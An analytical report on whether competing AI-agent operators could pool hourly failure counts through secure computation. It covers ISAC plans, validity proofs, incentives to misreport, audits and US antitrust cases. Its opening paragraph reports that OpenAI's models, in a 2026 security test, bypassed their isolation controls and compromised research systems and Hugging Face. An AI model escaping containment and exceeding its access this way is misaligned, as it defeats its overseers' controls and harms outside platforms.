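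Incidents already involve both members and non-members of the Forum. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that during an internal security test in July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and data. Only OpenAI was a member of the Forum, and each company was able to record a different part of the incident.

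### The proposed AI-ISAC

The White House's AI strategy of July 2025 called for an ISAC devoted to AI, led by DHS. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a memo with several options was still going through the government. He knew of no launch date and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already did among themselves, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that the center had opened.

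Meserole argued in June that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. He also advised focusing on meaningful signals rather than volume. An hourly failure count from one operator is the sort of volume he meant, but an alarm computed from all five operators' counts would be a single, rare message that an existing body could easily distribute.

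The Trump administration has created other bodies. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes a June 2026 order that called for a clearinghouse under the Treasury Department to coordinate how software vulnerabilities are found and fixes distributed. A month later the government announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share the vulnerabilities they found. The group includes developers of open-source models, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), so it may reach some companies that the Forum does not.

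In October President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that it is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA already has relationships with many of those operators but had no visible part in the task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with those operators without the agency.

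The legal basis for sharing is unsettled too. The 2015 law that protects companies when they exchange threat indicators is due to expire on 11 December 2026. DHS has set up a new council for discussions with critical industries, but Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that the council lacks its predecessor's liability protections.

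On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. It also considered standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share security information, but EconoTimes reports no decision on either topic. Common definitions of an incident could help operators agree on what to count as a failed task. Operators would still have to arrange the hourly count themselves, because these plans deal with vulnerabilities, attacks and incidents, and none is reported to cover routine telemetry.

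## Whether competitors would report truthfully

The accuracy of a joint hourly count depends on the figures the operators submit. With secret shares, nobody can spot an odd series and ask its owner about it, so the secrecy that protects A's count can also hide a false one. The servers can check that a hidden figure is well formed, but this doesn't show that it is true.

### What a proof can check

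In *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017), each participant sends a validity proof along with its shares. Suppose the operators report counts in whole thousands and agree that none can exceed 63. Each count can then be written with six binary digits. For example, 40 is 101000.

1. A splits the count and each of its six digits into shares for servers X and Y.
2. The servers check that the digits make up the count, here 32 + 8 = 40. This takes only addition and multiplication by known numbers, so each server can work on its own shares.
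3. They must also check that each digit b is 0 or 1, which is true exactly when b × (b − 1) = 0. To save the servers six multiplications of hidden numbers, A does them itself. It encodes the numbers it multiplied in two polynomials, f and g, and the results in a third, h, which should equal f × g.
4. The servers pick a random point that A could not have predicted and test whether h equals f × g there.

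If A cheats, the test can succeed at no more than 13 points. The servers choose from about 2¹²⁸ points, so A has practically no chance of getting away with submitting 5 million, or −10 thousand to pull the total down. The servers learn only that A's count is in range.

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) provides similar checks for systems that use pairwise masks and a single server. Each participant sends a *commitment*, a sealed version of its input that it cannot change later, and proves that the sealed input is within the limits. In one version, an invalid input stops the whole computation. Another version identifies the cheating participant and removes its input. This suits rivals better because no operator can block the alarm by sending a bad proof, but it assumes that the server follows the protocol.

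Prio also depends on honest servers. One is enough to keep the counts private, but the result is reliable only if both are honest. *SCIF*, by Su, Bangalore and colleagues, identifies the same weakness in several of Prio's successors. This weakness is another reason not to let A or B run a server.

Even with honest servers, A could submit 4 thousand instead of 40 thousand. In binary, 4 is 000100, which passes every check. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh acknowledge that a car can always misreport its speed within the permitted range. The table shows how two false reports would affect the warning statistic if the correlation between operators rose from 0 to 0.5. All figures are in thousands.

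| What A submits | Average total | Normal standard deviation | Standard deviation after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 100 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| A tenth of the truth | 64 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| 40 every hour | 100 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

An alarm set to go off at a variance of 40 (a standard deviation of 6.3) would do so only if A reported truthfully. If A reported a tenth of its true figure, the lie would be easy to notice because the total would drop by 36 thousand in the first hour. If A instead reported its average of 40 thousand every hour, the average would stay the same, and only a gradual fall in the variance would reveal the lie.

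Misreporting does less damage when it is consistent. If A had misreported in either way from the first day, the group would have set its threshold using the distorted totals, and the standard deviation would still rise by about half. An operator does the most harm if it reports honestly in calm periods and stops doing so when trouble begins.

### Why an operator might misreport

If regulators investigate after an alarm, an operator has more reason to understate its failures as they mount. Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026), in *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, describe a similar problem among banks that pool signs of money laundering. Every bank benefits from better detection, but the one that reports a risky customer bears the cost of the investigation and may lose business, so banks understate risk.

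An operator might instead want to cause an alarm. Suppose an alarm requires every operator to run its agents at half speed for an hour. If traffic is proportional to failures, A loses five times as much business as E. E could report 50 thousand failures instead of 8 thousand, which would raise the total to 142 thousand and still pass the range check.

The antivirus industry has had trouble with false reports in a shared pool. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) describes an experiment in which a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal, a service that shares suspicious files among security companies, that Kaspersky's software had flagged them. Within about ten days, as many as 14 companies had labelled them dangerous. Former Kaspersky employees later told Reuters that the company had gone on to doctor files to harm competitors, which Kaspersky denied. Kaspersky Lab (2015)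 said it was itself among the victims of an unknown party that uploaded bad files in 2012. Operators cannot examine a hidden count the way antivirus companies could examine a suspicious file.

A false figure can also mislead rivals without misleading the company that sent it. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner and Pashaliev, 2023) shows that rational competitors may distort their inputs so heavily that nobody learns anything useful, even when the task is only to estimate an average. If the five operators publish a total, B can subtract the error it introduced and recover the right figure. If they publish only an alarm, B usually cannot undo the error and loses the warning too, which is another reason to publish only the alarm.

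The most common motive for misreporting may be to save the time engineers spend on accurate counting, for example by resubmitting last week's figure. According to *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), when a joint project rewards participants for what they say they contributed, their best strategy is to claim the best possible result and skip the work.

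### What economic models predict

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that spend money to prevent security breaches. Each also benefits from whatever fraction of its security work the other shares. A firm chooses its spending to minimise

(probability of a breach × loss from a breach) + spending.

The model deliberately leaves out one competitive motive by assuming that neither firm gains when the other suffers a breach. In its simplest version, a dollar of shared spending protects a firm as much as a dollar of its own. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million if neither shared.

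| Firm 1 shares | Firm 2 shares | Firm 1 spends ($ million) | Firm 2 spends ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Half | Half | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Nothing | Half | 5 | 10 |

Both firms are equally secure in every row. Sharing saves each firm a third, but firm 1 saves more by sharing nothing, because firm 2 then has to spend more and firm 1 receives half the benefit. Firm 2 has the same incentive. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is no sharing. Even if an outside body enforces sharing, each firm spends too little because it ignores the benefit to the other.

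The model is probably too pessimistic about telemetry, which operators already collect for their own use. A's count also doesn't replace B's own monitoring the way a shared defence replaces a purchased one. The model is too optimistic in another respect, because in it each firm can see how much the other shares, and secret shares would hide that.

Most earlier models of trade associations assumed that members told the truth. Gordon and colleagues cite an exception, a 1993 model by Amir Ziv in which firms share their production costs and then decide how much to produce. Each firm understates its costs so that competitors will expect it to produce a lot and leave it more of the market. Failures are a kind of cost, so operators that wanted to look strong would also underreport them.

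Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, put competition at the center. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. They first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set prices. Demand for a firm's product falls with its own price and rises with its rival's. Demand also shifts by

own investment − k × rival's investment + d × (rival's investment × fraction the rival shares) − leakage cost.

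Here k measures how many customers a firm loses when its rival looks more secure, and d measures how much a rival's sharing reassures the firm's own customers. The leakage cost is the business a firm loses if its shared information gets out.

If d is positive, even selfish firms benefit from some sharing. When a firm shares more, demand for its rival's product increases, the rival raises its price, and the firm can then charge more too. Sharing therefore weakens price competition, and firms share more when their products are close substitutes. If d is negative, they share nothing.

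Sharing can also intensify price competition. When security costs grow with sales and shared information reduces a rival's cost per unit, the rival can cut its price, so firms share less. In the main version of the model, firms left to themselves share less than would be best for society, so Gal-Or and Ghose favour coordination, provided firms do not use it to fix prices.

If a pool of operators mainly reassures customers, operators have a reason to take part, though prices may rise. If it mainly prevents wasted retries, it lowers the cost of each task and customers may pay less, but each operator gains less from helping its rivals. Both models cover only how much firms share, not whether they report truthfully.

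### Rewarding those who report

The group could give results only to operators that have reported. This discloses nothing new and discourages operators from withholding reports, though not from lying. The other operators can at least see when a report is missing, because the group has to announce who reported each hour. An operator might skip its worst hours on purpose, or the crisis that causes its failures might also stop its logging. Either way, the group should treat a missing report as a possible warning and require the operator to supply the figure later, for use only in audits.

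Other schemes vary the reward with the contribution. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, study firms that compete on the quality of their predictions. A firm might hide some of its data to make its rivals' predictions worse. Under the contract they propose, a central pool gives each firm just enough data for all profits to grow by the same percentage, and no firm gains by declaring less data than it has. But the contract doesn't address invented data, and operators can't divide an alarm into portions as they could a training dataset.

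The scheme in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) gives participants more of the others' data if their own submissions agree with it. This would suit operators badly, because if failures were shifting back and forth between A and B, their honest figures would disagree, and both would get more data by reporting a normal hour. Scoring also creates new motives to cheat. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes that participants will try to inflate their own scores or undermine those of others.

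### Audits and cross-checks

Commitments make a later audit possible. Each hour, A publishes

C = gˣ × hʳ,

where x is its count, r is a fresh random number, and g and h are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical group. C reveals nothing about x, and A cannot feasibly find another count that fits it. Multiplying the five operators' commitments together gives a commitment to their total. If the group also publishes the sum of the five random numbers, anyone can check the total, so A cannot commit to 40 thousand and submit 4 thousand. If the total stays hidden, each operator must instead prove that its commitment matches its submission, as in the TAPAS system of Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou.

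An independent auditor then picks, say, 20 of the month's 720 hours at random. For those hours, A reveals x and r and shows the logs behind the count. If A falsified a tenth of its reports, the auditor has about an 88% chance of picking at least one of them. If A falsified only one, the chance is under 3%, so the auditor should also check the hours around every alarm and known incident. A should also commit to a digital fingerprint of its logs every hour, so it cannot rewrite them before the audit.

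Audits raise the privacy problem again, because someone outside the company reads its raw records. But the auditor sees only a small share of them, weeks later, and rivals only need to learn whether the company passed. Audits seem to be the best single remedy for false reporting, although an auditor can't find failures that the company never logged.

Another company has a record of some of those failures. Ni and colleagues note that a transfer between two banks appears in both banks' data. Similarly, if A's agent calls B's platform and the call fails, both companies may log it. Suppose 6 thousand of A's 40 thousand failures are on calls to B. The servers could compare A's figure with B's in secret and reveal only whether they differed by more than 5%. A would have to include those failures in its total, so it could not report fewer than 6 thousand without being caught, unless B colluded.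 The other 34 thousand would remain unchecked. The comparison reveals little, but if the figures don't match, somebody must look at both companies' logs to find out who is wrong.

### Limiting the damage, and punishing it

Statistics that are less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median, can limit the harm from one false report. Suppose each operator divides its count by its own usual level, so that all five figures are near 1.0 in a normal hour. If A falsely reports 0.1, the average falls to 0.82, but the median hardly moves. However, the median would also hardly move if failures really doubled at A and B, which together have 65% of the total. The median also discloses more than an average, because it is always one operator's actual figure.

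Tighter ranges have similar drawbacks. Limiting A to between 25 and 55 thousand, and E to between 4 and 12 thousand, would block A's false report of 4 thousand and E's of 50 thousand, but A could still report 40 thousand every hour. The limits would also reject an honest report of a severe outage and show everyone roughly how large each operator is.

A contract or a law can punish false reports only if someone can detect them. Ni and colleagues warn that firms may comply in form but not in substance. In their simulations of banks, compulsory sharing achieved 56% of the best possible outcome for society, barely more than the 54% with no sharing. When banks also earned credit for reports that later proved accurate, the figure was 87%. These results come from a model and synthetic transactions, so the gap between compulsory sharing with and without credit matters more than the exact percentages.

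Operators could use similar rewards by forecasting trouble as well as counting failures. Each would state the probability of serious instability in the next day, then pay a penalty proportional to

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if instability occurred and 0 if it did not. If A believes the risk is 20%, saying so gives an average penalty of 0.16, while saying zero gives 0.20. Honesty is cheapest as long as A gains less from looking safe than it loses in penalties. Anyone who sees a single penalty can work out the forecast, so the group should publish only totals over many days. Serious instability may also be too rare to provide much of a test.

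Any legal duty to report should penalise operators for false figures but never for high ones, because an operator that faces a fine for having 60,000 failures has a strong reason to report 40,000.

### When honest reports do not add up

Honest operators can produce a misleading total if they count different things. Suppose an agent fails a task twice and succeeds on the third attempt. An operator that counts failed attempts records two failures, and one that counts failed tasks records none. Operators may also disagree about whether a model's refusal is a failure, or how long a delay counts as a timeout. If operator A's agent gives up on operator B's platform after 30 seconds and B answers after 35, A records a failure and B records a success, so a cross-check would wrongly suggest that one of them was lying.

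Mismatched clocks cause subtler errors. If operator A starts its hourly counts at half past and its rivals start theirs on the hour, A will record about half of all brief shared disturbances in a different hour from its rivals, and the correlation those disturbances cause will look much weaker than it is. If the operators report counts every minute, a clock that is wrong by one minute could hide the correlation almost entirely.

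Sampling can cause a false alarm. Many companies keep only a fraction of their logs and scale up the counts. If A keeps a random 1% of its failure records, it estimates its 40 thousand failures from about 400, which adds about 4 to the total's normal variance of 25. If A later cuts the sample to 0.1% to save storage, the added variance rises to about 40. This brings the total's variance to about 65, above the alarm threshold of 40, though nothing has happened to the agents. Operators should count every failure before they discard any logs.

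The group can find many of these differences without seeing real data. It could write a set of artificial logs containing retries, timeouts, refusals and late entries, and have each operator run its counting software on them. All five should get the same counts. Every report should also include the version number of that software, and the operators should run any new version alongside the old one for a month before adopting it.

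## When US antitrust law allows competitors to exchange data

Audits and common definitions would make the operators' pooled figures more reliable, but US antitrust enforcers would also consider the exchange riskier, because rivals can coordinate more easily when they trust one another's figures. No federal statute forbids competitors from exchanging data as such. But there has been no general official guidance on which exchanges are safe since December 2024, so the operators would have to rely on court decisions, recent settlements and a few letters from the Justice Department.

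### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but courts read it as covering only unreasonable restraints. The five operators would clearly have an agreement, because each would promise to contribute its counts. Any dispute would be about whether the agreement harmed competition.

Some agreements are unlawful *per se*, which means courts condemn them without considering their purpose or whether they did any harm. Agreements between rivals to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output are per se violations.

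Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, usually in three steps.

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices. Evidence that the companies have market power and that the agreement is likely to do harm can also be enough.
2. The companies show that the agreement had a benefit for competition, such as a better product.
3. The plaintiff tries to show that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way. If that fails, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

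The Justice Department can prosecute antitrust violations or sue to stop them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies much the same rules under its own statute, and states and injured customers can also sue. A customer who wins can recover three times its loss.

### Five cases on exchanging information

An exchange of information can violate Section 1 by itself if a court applying the rule of reason finds that it did more harm than good. It can also be evidence of a secret agreement on prices, which is unlawful per se. If A to E all raised their prices by 10% in the same week, that alone would not prove an agreement, because four of them may have followed the first. A jury could more readily infer one if they had also been sending one another their current prices.

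In *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921), 365 hardwood producers with about a third of national output sent their trade association daily reports on every sale, including the price and the buyer's name. The association circulated the details to all of them. The Supreme Court found the plan unlawful, mainly because it combined detailed reports with discussion of future output and advice from the association's manager of statistics to restrict production.

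Four years later, in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers Association v. United States* (1925), the Court allowed an exchange among 22 companies that made about 70% of the flooring in question. Their association circulated summaries of quantities, prices and stocks that named no company. The figures covered only completed sales, buyers could see them, and nobody proved that members had discussed future prices. These features mattered more than the companies' combined market share, which was twice as large as in the hardwood case. The operators' hourly total would also name no company, but it would be far more recent than the association's figures.

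In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), eighteen makers of cardboard boxes, with about 90% of shipments from plants in the Southeast, occasionally asked one another for the latest price to a particular customer. Each answered because it expected the same favour in return. The exchanges involved no trade association or regular reports. The Supreme Court found a violation even though nobody had agreed to charge a particular price and prices had been falling. It relied on both the information exchanged, which was current prices to named customers, and the market, in which a few sellers dominated and competed mainly on price.

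*United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) was a criminal case against plasterboard makers who telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering customers. The eight largest makers had about 94% of national sales. The Supreme Court held that the convictions could not stand because the trial judge had told jurors to presume criminal intent from an effect on prices. It added that exchanging prices is not unlawful per se and can sometimes make a market more competitive. The Court said judges should look chiefly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information exchanged.

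*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) is the closest of the five to the operators' plan, because a third party combined the data. Fourteen oil companies, which allegedly employed 80% to 90% of the industry's managerial, professional and technical staff, compared salaries through a consultant. An employee claimed that this kept pay down. Despite the consultant's involvement, a federal appeals court let her case proceed under the rule of reason, without deciding whether the exchange was unlawful. The court pointed to allegations that the data were current, that some averages covered as few as three companies, that the companies met to discuss the results, and that employees could not see them.

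### The former safety zone

In 1996 the Justice Department and the FTC gave health-care providers more definite rules in their *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care*. The agencies said they would not challenge surveys of prices and wages that fell within a "safety zone", except in extraordinary circumstances. Lawyers in other industries came to use the zone's conditions as a rule of thumb.

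| Condition | The five operators' hourly total |
|---|---|
| A third party manages the survey | Met, if outside organisations run both servers |
| The data are more than three months old | Not met, because the data are minutes old |
| At least five providers contribute to each statistic | Met, until one operator fails to report |
| No provider accounts for more than 25% of a statistic | Not met, because A accounts for 40% |
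| Recipients cannot identify any provider's figures | Doubtful, because B can work out an upper limit for A |

To solve the problem of A's share, the operators could admit new members with a combined 60 thousand failures an hour, which would reduce A's share to 25%. Alternatively, they could publish the equally weighted average of ratios described earlier, in which each operator has a 20% weight.

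The age limit is a more basic obstacle, because a warning based on figures from the previous quarter would be useless. However, the operators could meet the limit by waiting three months before publishing totals for research.

If a survey fell outside the zone, the agencies would assess it under the rule of reason, and it could still be lawful.

### Withdrawn guidance and the 2026 inquiry

The Justice Department withdrew the health-care statements in February 2023, calling them outdated and too permissive about information sharing, and the FTC followed in July. In late 2024 both agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, which included advice on exchanging sensitive information, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026).

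The FTC and DOJ withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024, according to Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* (2026). The agencies said the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions and relied on methods of analysis that had not kept up with computer science, business strategy and economics, according to Mondaq's *The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance*. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented.

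On 23 February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into replacement guidance, which the Justice Department said would build on the 2000 guidelines. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) lists information and data sharing among the inquiry's topics, along with algorithmic pricing. The FTC asked for comments by 24 April. The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have published a draft by early December.

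Withdrawing the guidance removed an assurance about enforcement, but it did not change the Sherman Act or overrule *Maple Flooring*. That assurance matters most to companies planning something new.

### Agri Stats and its reports for meat processors

Two recent cases better show what enforcers now object to. In September 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which had pooled data for nearly all large US chicken, pork and turkey processors. The complaint appears in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026). Agri Stats took data directly from processors' internal accounts, audited it, converted it to common measures and sent back reports hundreds of pages long. It refused to sell the reports to grocery stores, farmers or workers.

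Some of its methods are similar to ones that would help the operators. It gave reports only to processors that supplied complete data for all their plants, a policy it called "give-to-get", just as a pool might give results only to operators that report. The government argued that this rule and the audits made coordination easier because processors could not hide figures from one another.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) presents evidence that the exchange raised prices. An economist working for the government found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7%, and turkey prices by up to 13.6%, when processors in those markets stopped taking part. Bacon prices rose by more than 20% after Agri Stats began reporting on bacon and fell by about 8.6% after it stopped. The economist adjusted for other influences on pork and turkey prices, but his results were not tested at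 trial.

In April 2026, a judge refused to decide the case in Agri Stats' favour without a trial, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026). The parties filed a proposed settlement on 7 May. Agri Stats has had to follow the settlement's terms since the court approved an interim order on 18 May. The public could comment for 60 days from 5 June, after which the judge must decide whether the settlement is in the public interest. There was no public sign of a final judgment by early December.

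The settlement bans the reports on sales prices and allows other reports on several conditions.

- The data must be at least 45 days old on average, and data that reflect production decisions must be at least 90 days old.
- Most production, cost and labour figures must be averages for the industry or for a quarter of it, not figures for one company or plant.
- A statistic that covers at least half the sales in a segment must include at least three processors, with none above 70% of the data.
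- Anyone must be able to buy most of the reports on reasonable terms.

The operators' total would easily meet the limits on numbers and shares, since it has five contributors and A supplies 40%. It would also meet a stricter rule for new products in the price reports of Agri Stats' subsidiary, which requires data from at least five processors, with none above 50%. But the total would again fail the requirement on the age of the data, and it would fail the one on public access if only the operators could see it.

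These terms bind only Agri Stats, and both sides accepted them to avoid a trial, so they are not a new safety zone. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against concentrated markets, considers them too weak because processors could still post sensitive figures on a website where their rivals would see them. Private lawsuits have also led to restrictions. Vickers (2026), in *Agri Stats settlement ends direct purchasers’ US pork price-fixing claims*, reports that a judge gave final approval in September to a settlement in which Agri Stats agreed to change its conduct.

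### RealPage and recommended rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department filed its complaint in *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* in August 2024. The software used confidential data from competing buildings, but its main output was a recommended rent, not a table of what rivals charged. A landlord could therefore benefit from its rivals' data without seeing it.

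In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement under which its software may not use rivals' confidential data to recommend rents, with limited exceptions (Justice Department, 2025). RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. In a July 2026 filing, the Justice Department still referred to the court's entry of the judgment as a future event, and no later report of its entry has appeared.

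That filing was the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a landlord in the same case. It defines competitively sensitive information to include data about a property that could reasonably indicate current or future supply, demand or prices, alone or "when aggregated" with data from other properties. Its examples include vacancies and the number of people who come to view apartments, as well as rents. An operator's task count is closer to those examples than to a security indicator. The definition applies only to this settlement, but it shows that data can be sensitive without containing a price.

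A company that settles with the federal government can still face claims from states and private plaintiffs. According to Courthouse News, the judge approved the government's settlement with Greystar, a large landlord, while the company's $7 million agreement with nine states still awaited approval. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states told the court in September 2026 that they could continue their own case against RealPage. In October another judge gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements between renters and landlords, according to Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. A lawyer quoted by Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, said this was not necessarily the final word on algorithmic pricing.

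### Whether encryption changes the analysis

Secret sharing would remove the most obvious antitrust danger, because no operator would receive a rival's count. No consultant could advise several competitors while having access to all their figures, as Agri Stats' staff did. If a plaintiff claimed that the pool had helped the operators fix prices, they could produce the program and every result it had released, which would show precisely what each operator could have learned from the pool.

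But judges and enforcers also look at what companies can do with the output. If servers X and Y used encrypted data to compute a recommended price for each operator, the scheme would resemble RealPage's even if the cryptography worked perfectly.

The Justice Department's explanation of the Agri Stats settlement describes three ways in which exchanging information can harm competition. Companies may compete less hard because they can predict how rivals will react, companies that are already colluding can check whether anyone is cheating, and others may find it easier to start colluding. The department examines how sensitive, detailed, recent and reliable the information is, and whether buyers can see it too. It warns that even averages and anonymous data can cause harm.

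| Feature | Agri Stats' old reports | Published hourly total | Hidden alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Prices, output, costs and profit margins | Failures, which partly follow output | Whether failures have become unstable |
| Detail | Individual products, plants and companies | One figure for five companies | Yes or no |
| Age | 6 to 13 days (weekly) or 30 to 60 days (monthly) | Minutes | Minutes |
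| Reliability | Audited | High, if audited | High, if audited |
| Access | Processors only | The operators' choice | The operators' choice |

Encryption improves the first two rows only when the operators also publish less, because a total computed from secret shares is the same as one a consultant would compute in a spreadsheet. For antitrust purposes, the main advantage of secure computation is that the group can release only an alarm, without giving anyone the underlying figures.

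An alarm alone would be of little use to a cartel. Suppose the operators had secretly agreed not to take one another's customers. If the total were published, B could subtract its own count and look for signs that a rival was growing. B could learn almost nothing about a rival's growth from an alarm that stayed silent in 99% of hours.

Because this option exists, a published total could be harder to defend. At the third step of the rule of reason, a plaintiff could argue that a hidden alarm would have given the operators the same warning. The operators would need a good answer, such as evidence that engineers could not diagnose problems without the total.

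Deciding who can see the alarms is harder. The operators may want to keep an alarm from customers to avoid panic or to hide weaknesses from attackers. But the appeals court in *Todd* and the Justice Department in Agri Stats both treated one-sided access as a concern. If operator A knows that all five operators are in difficulty and its customer does not, A has an advantage in contract negotiations. Telling customers about an alarm at the same time as the operators would remove that advantage.

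### Failure counts, prices, capacity and demand

**Prices** are the most dangerous figures to exchange, because a company that knows a rival's current price can match it immediately. The warning statistics in the running example don't use prices. The group should also keep them out of any pricing formula, because if customers paid more whenever the failure total rose, the operators could profit by inflating it together. In June 2026 the Justice Department (2026) and 17 states sued egg producers, accusing them of jointly manipulating a price benchmark.

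**Capacity** can be nearly as sensitive, because operators have less reason to compete on price when they know their rivals are full. According to the Agri Stats complaint, the head of the chicken producer Sanderson Farms told investors in 2009 that it made no sense to increase production, because Agri Stats' information showed that "nobody's going to ramp up". Failure counts can also reveal capacity if they include timeouts and requests refused for lack of computing power. The group could not simply leave those errors out, because they are among the most useful for a warning.

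Demand is harder to infer from failures, because the total can rise when agents do more work or when a larger share of their tasks fails. If 2% of tasks normally fail, 100,000 failures suggest about 5 million tasks. But 120,000 failures could mean 6 million tasks at the same failure rate, or 5 million at a rate of 2.4%. Operators should avoid also publishing the number of tasks, which would remove this uncertainty. They could publish only the failure rate, which doesn't directly indicate demand.

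Of the three warning statistics, the correlation between operators is probably the least competitively sensitive. It can rise while the total remains at 100 thousand, so it reveals little about demand or spare capacity. An alarm on the total would be the most sensitive, because it would go off when the whole market was under strain.

How much an hourly figure helps a rival also depends on how operators set prices. One bad hour matters little if they change list prices a few times a year, but a rival could use the figure at once if they charged more at busy times. However, the Justice Department notes that data several months old can still be informative when companies renew contracts only once or twice a year. A long series of old totals could therefore help operators prepare for annual negotiations even if no single hour did.

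### What the operators do after an alarm

An alarm is much easier to defend if each operator decides for itself how to respond. The rule in the earlier example, which required every operator to run its agents at half speed for an hour, would be a joint limit on output, and a plaintiff would call it unlawful per se. The operators could reply that it was a narrow emergency measure that kept the service working for everyone and ask the court to apply the rule of reason, but how the court would decide is uncertain.

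Safety would not be a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument for assuming that competition itself was harmful. The operators would do better to argue that their rule improves competition, for example by keeping reliable services available to customers.

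Similar questions arose in the debate over slowing AI development in late 2026. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of experts whether existing law could already allow AI companies to agree to slow the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. Another senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

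The operators would need far less legal leeway to share the statistic than to agree on a slowdown. They could begin with an alarm that requires each operator only to investigate its own systems.

### Asking the Justice Department first

Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have several ways to work together on safety, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. Two established procedures would suit the operators.

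The first is a *business review letter*. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which replies by stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The companies must ask before they begin, and the department publishes the request and the reply, although it can withhold confidential business details. The process can take months. A favourable letter does not bind states or private plaintiffs, and the department may still challenge the plan later.

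The department has twice issued favourable letters about sharing cybersecurity information. In 2000 it reviewed a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, to let energy companies exchange good practices and information about vulnerabilities. Under the plan, participants could not discuss prices or recommend particular products. In 2014 the department reviewed TruSTAR, a platform from the security company CyberPoint on which members could report attacks anonymously and work on solutions. Members would not share competitively sensitive information such as prices.

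In both cases the department stressed that the information was technical and that sharing it could make systems more secure. An alarm about failing agents has a similar purpose, but unlike either plan, it depends on continuous figures that partly track each company's output. A hidden alarm with independent servers therefore seems a reasonable candidate for a favourable letter, while a published hourly total seems less certain to get one. A request could include the program, so that the department would know exactly what each operator would receive. If the operators later wanted another statistic, they might have to ask again.

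The second procedure is notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 for joint research and extended to joint production in 1993. The act requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, whether or not its members notify anyone. If they do notify, a plaintiff harmed by conduct within the notice can recover only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times that loss. The limit also applies to claims under similar state laws.

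To qualify for this limit, the operators must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. They must name the members and describe the venture's nature and objectives, and the government then publishes a notice. This process is much simpler than a business review because the agencies do not have to approve the plan, but that also means the operators do not learn whether the agencies would challenge it.

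The act covers systematic study, testing, and the collection and analysis of research or production information. The trial on past incidents suggested earlier should fit well. A permanent alarm service is a less obvious fit, though the operators could argue that it analyses information about producing their services. The act does not protect exchanges of information about costs, sales, prices or profitability unless the venture reasonably needs them, which is another reason to keep customer names and revenue out of the trial data.

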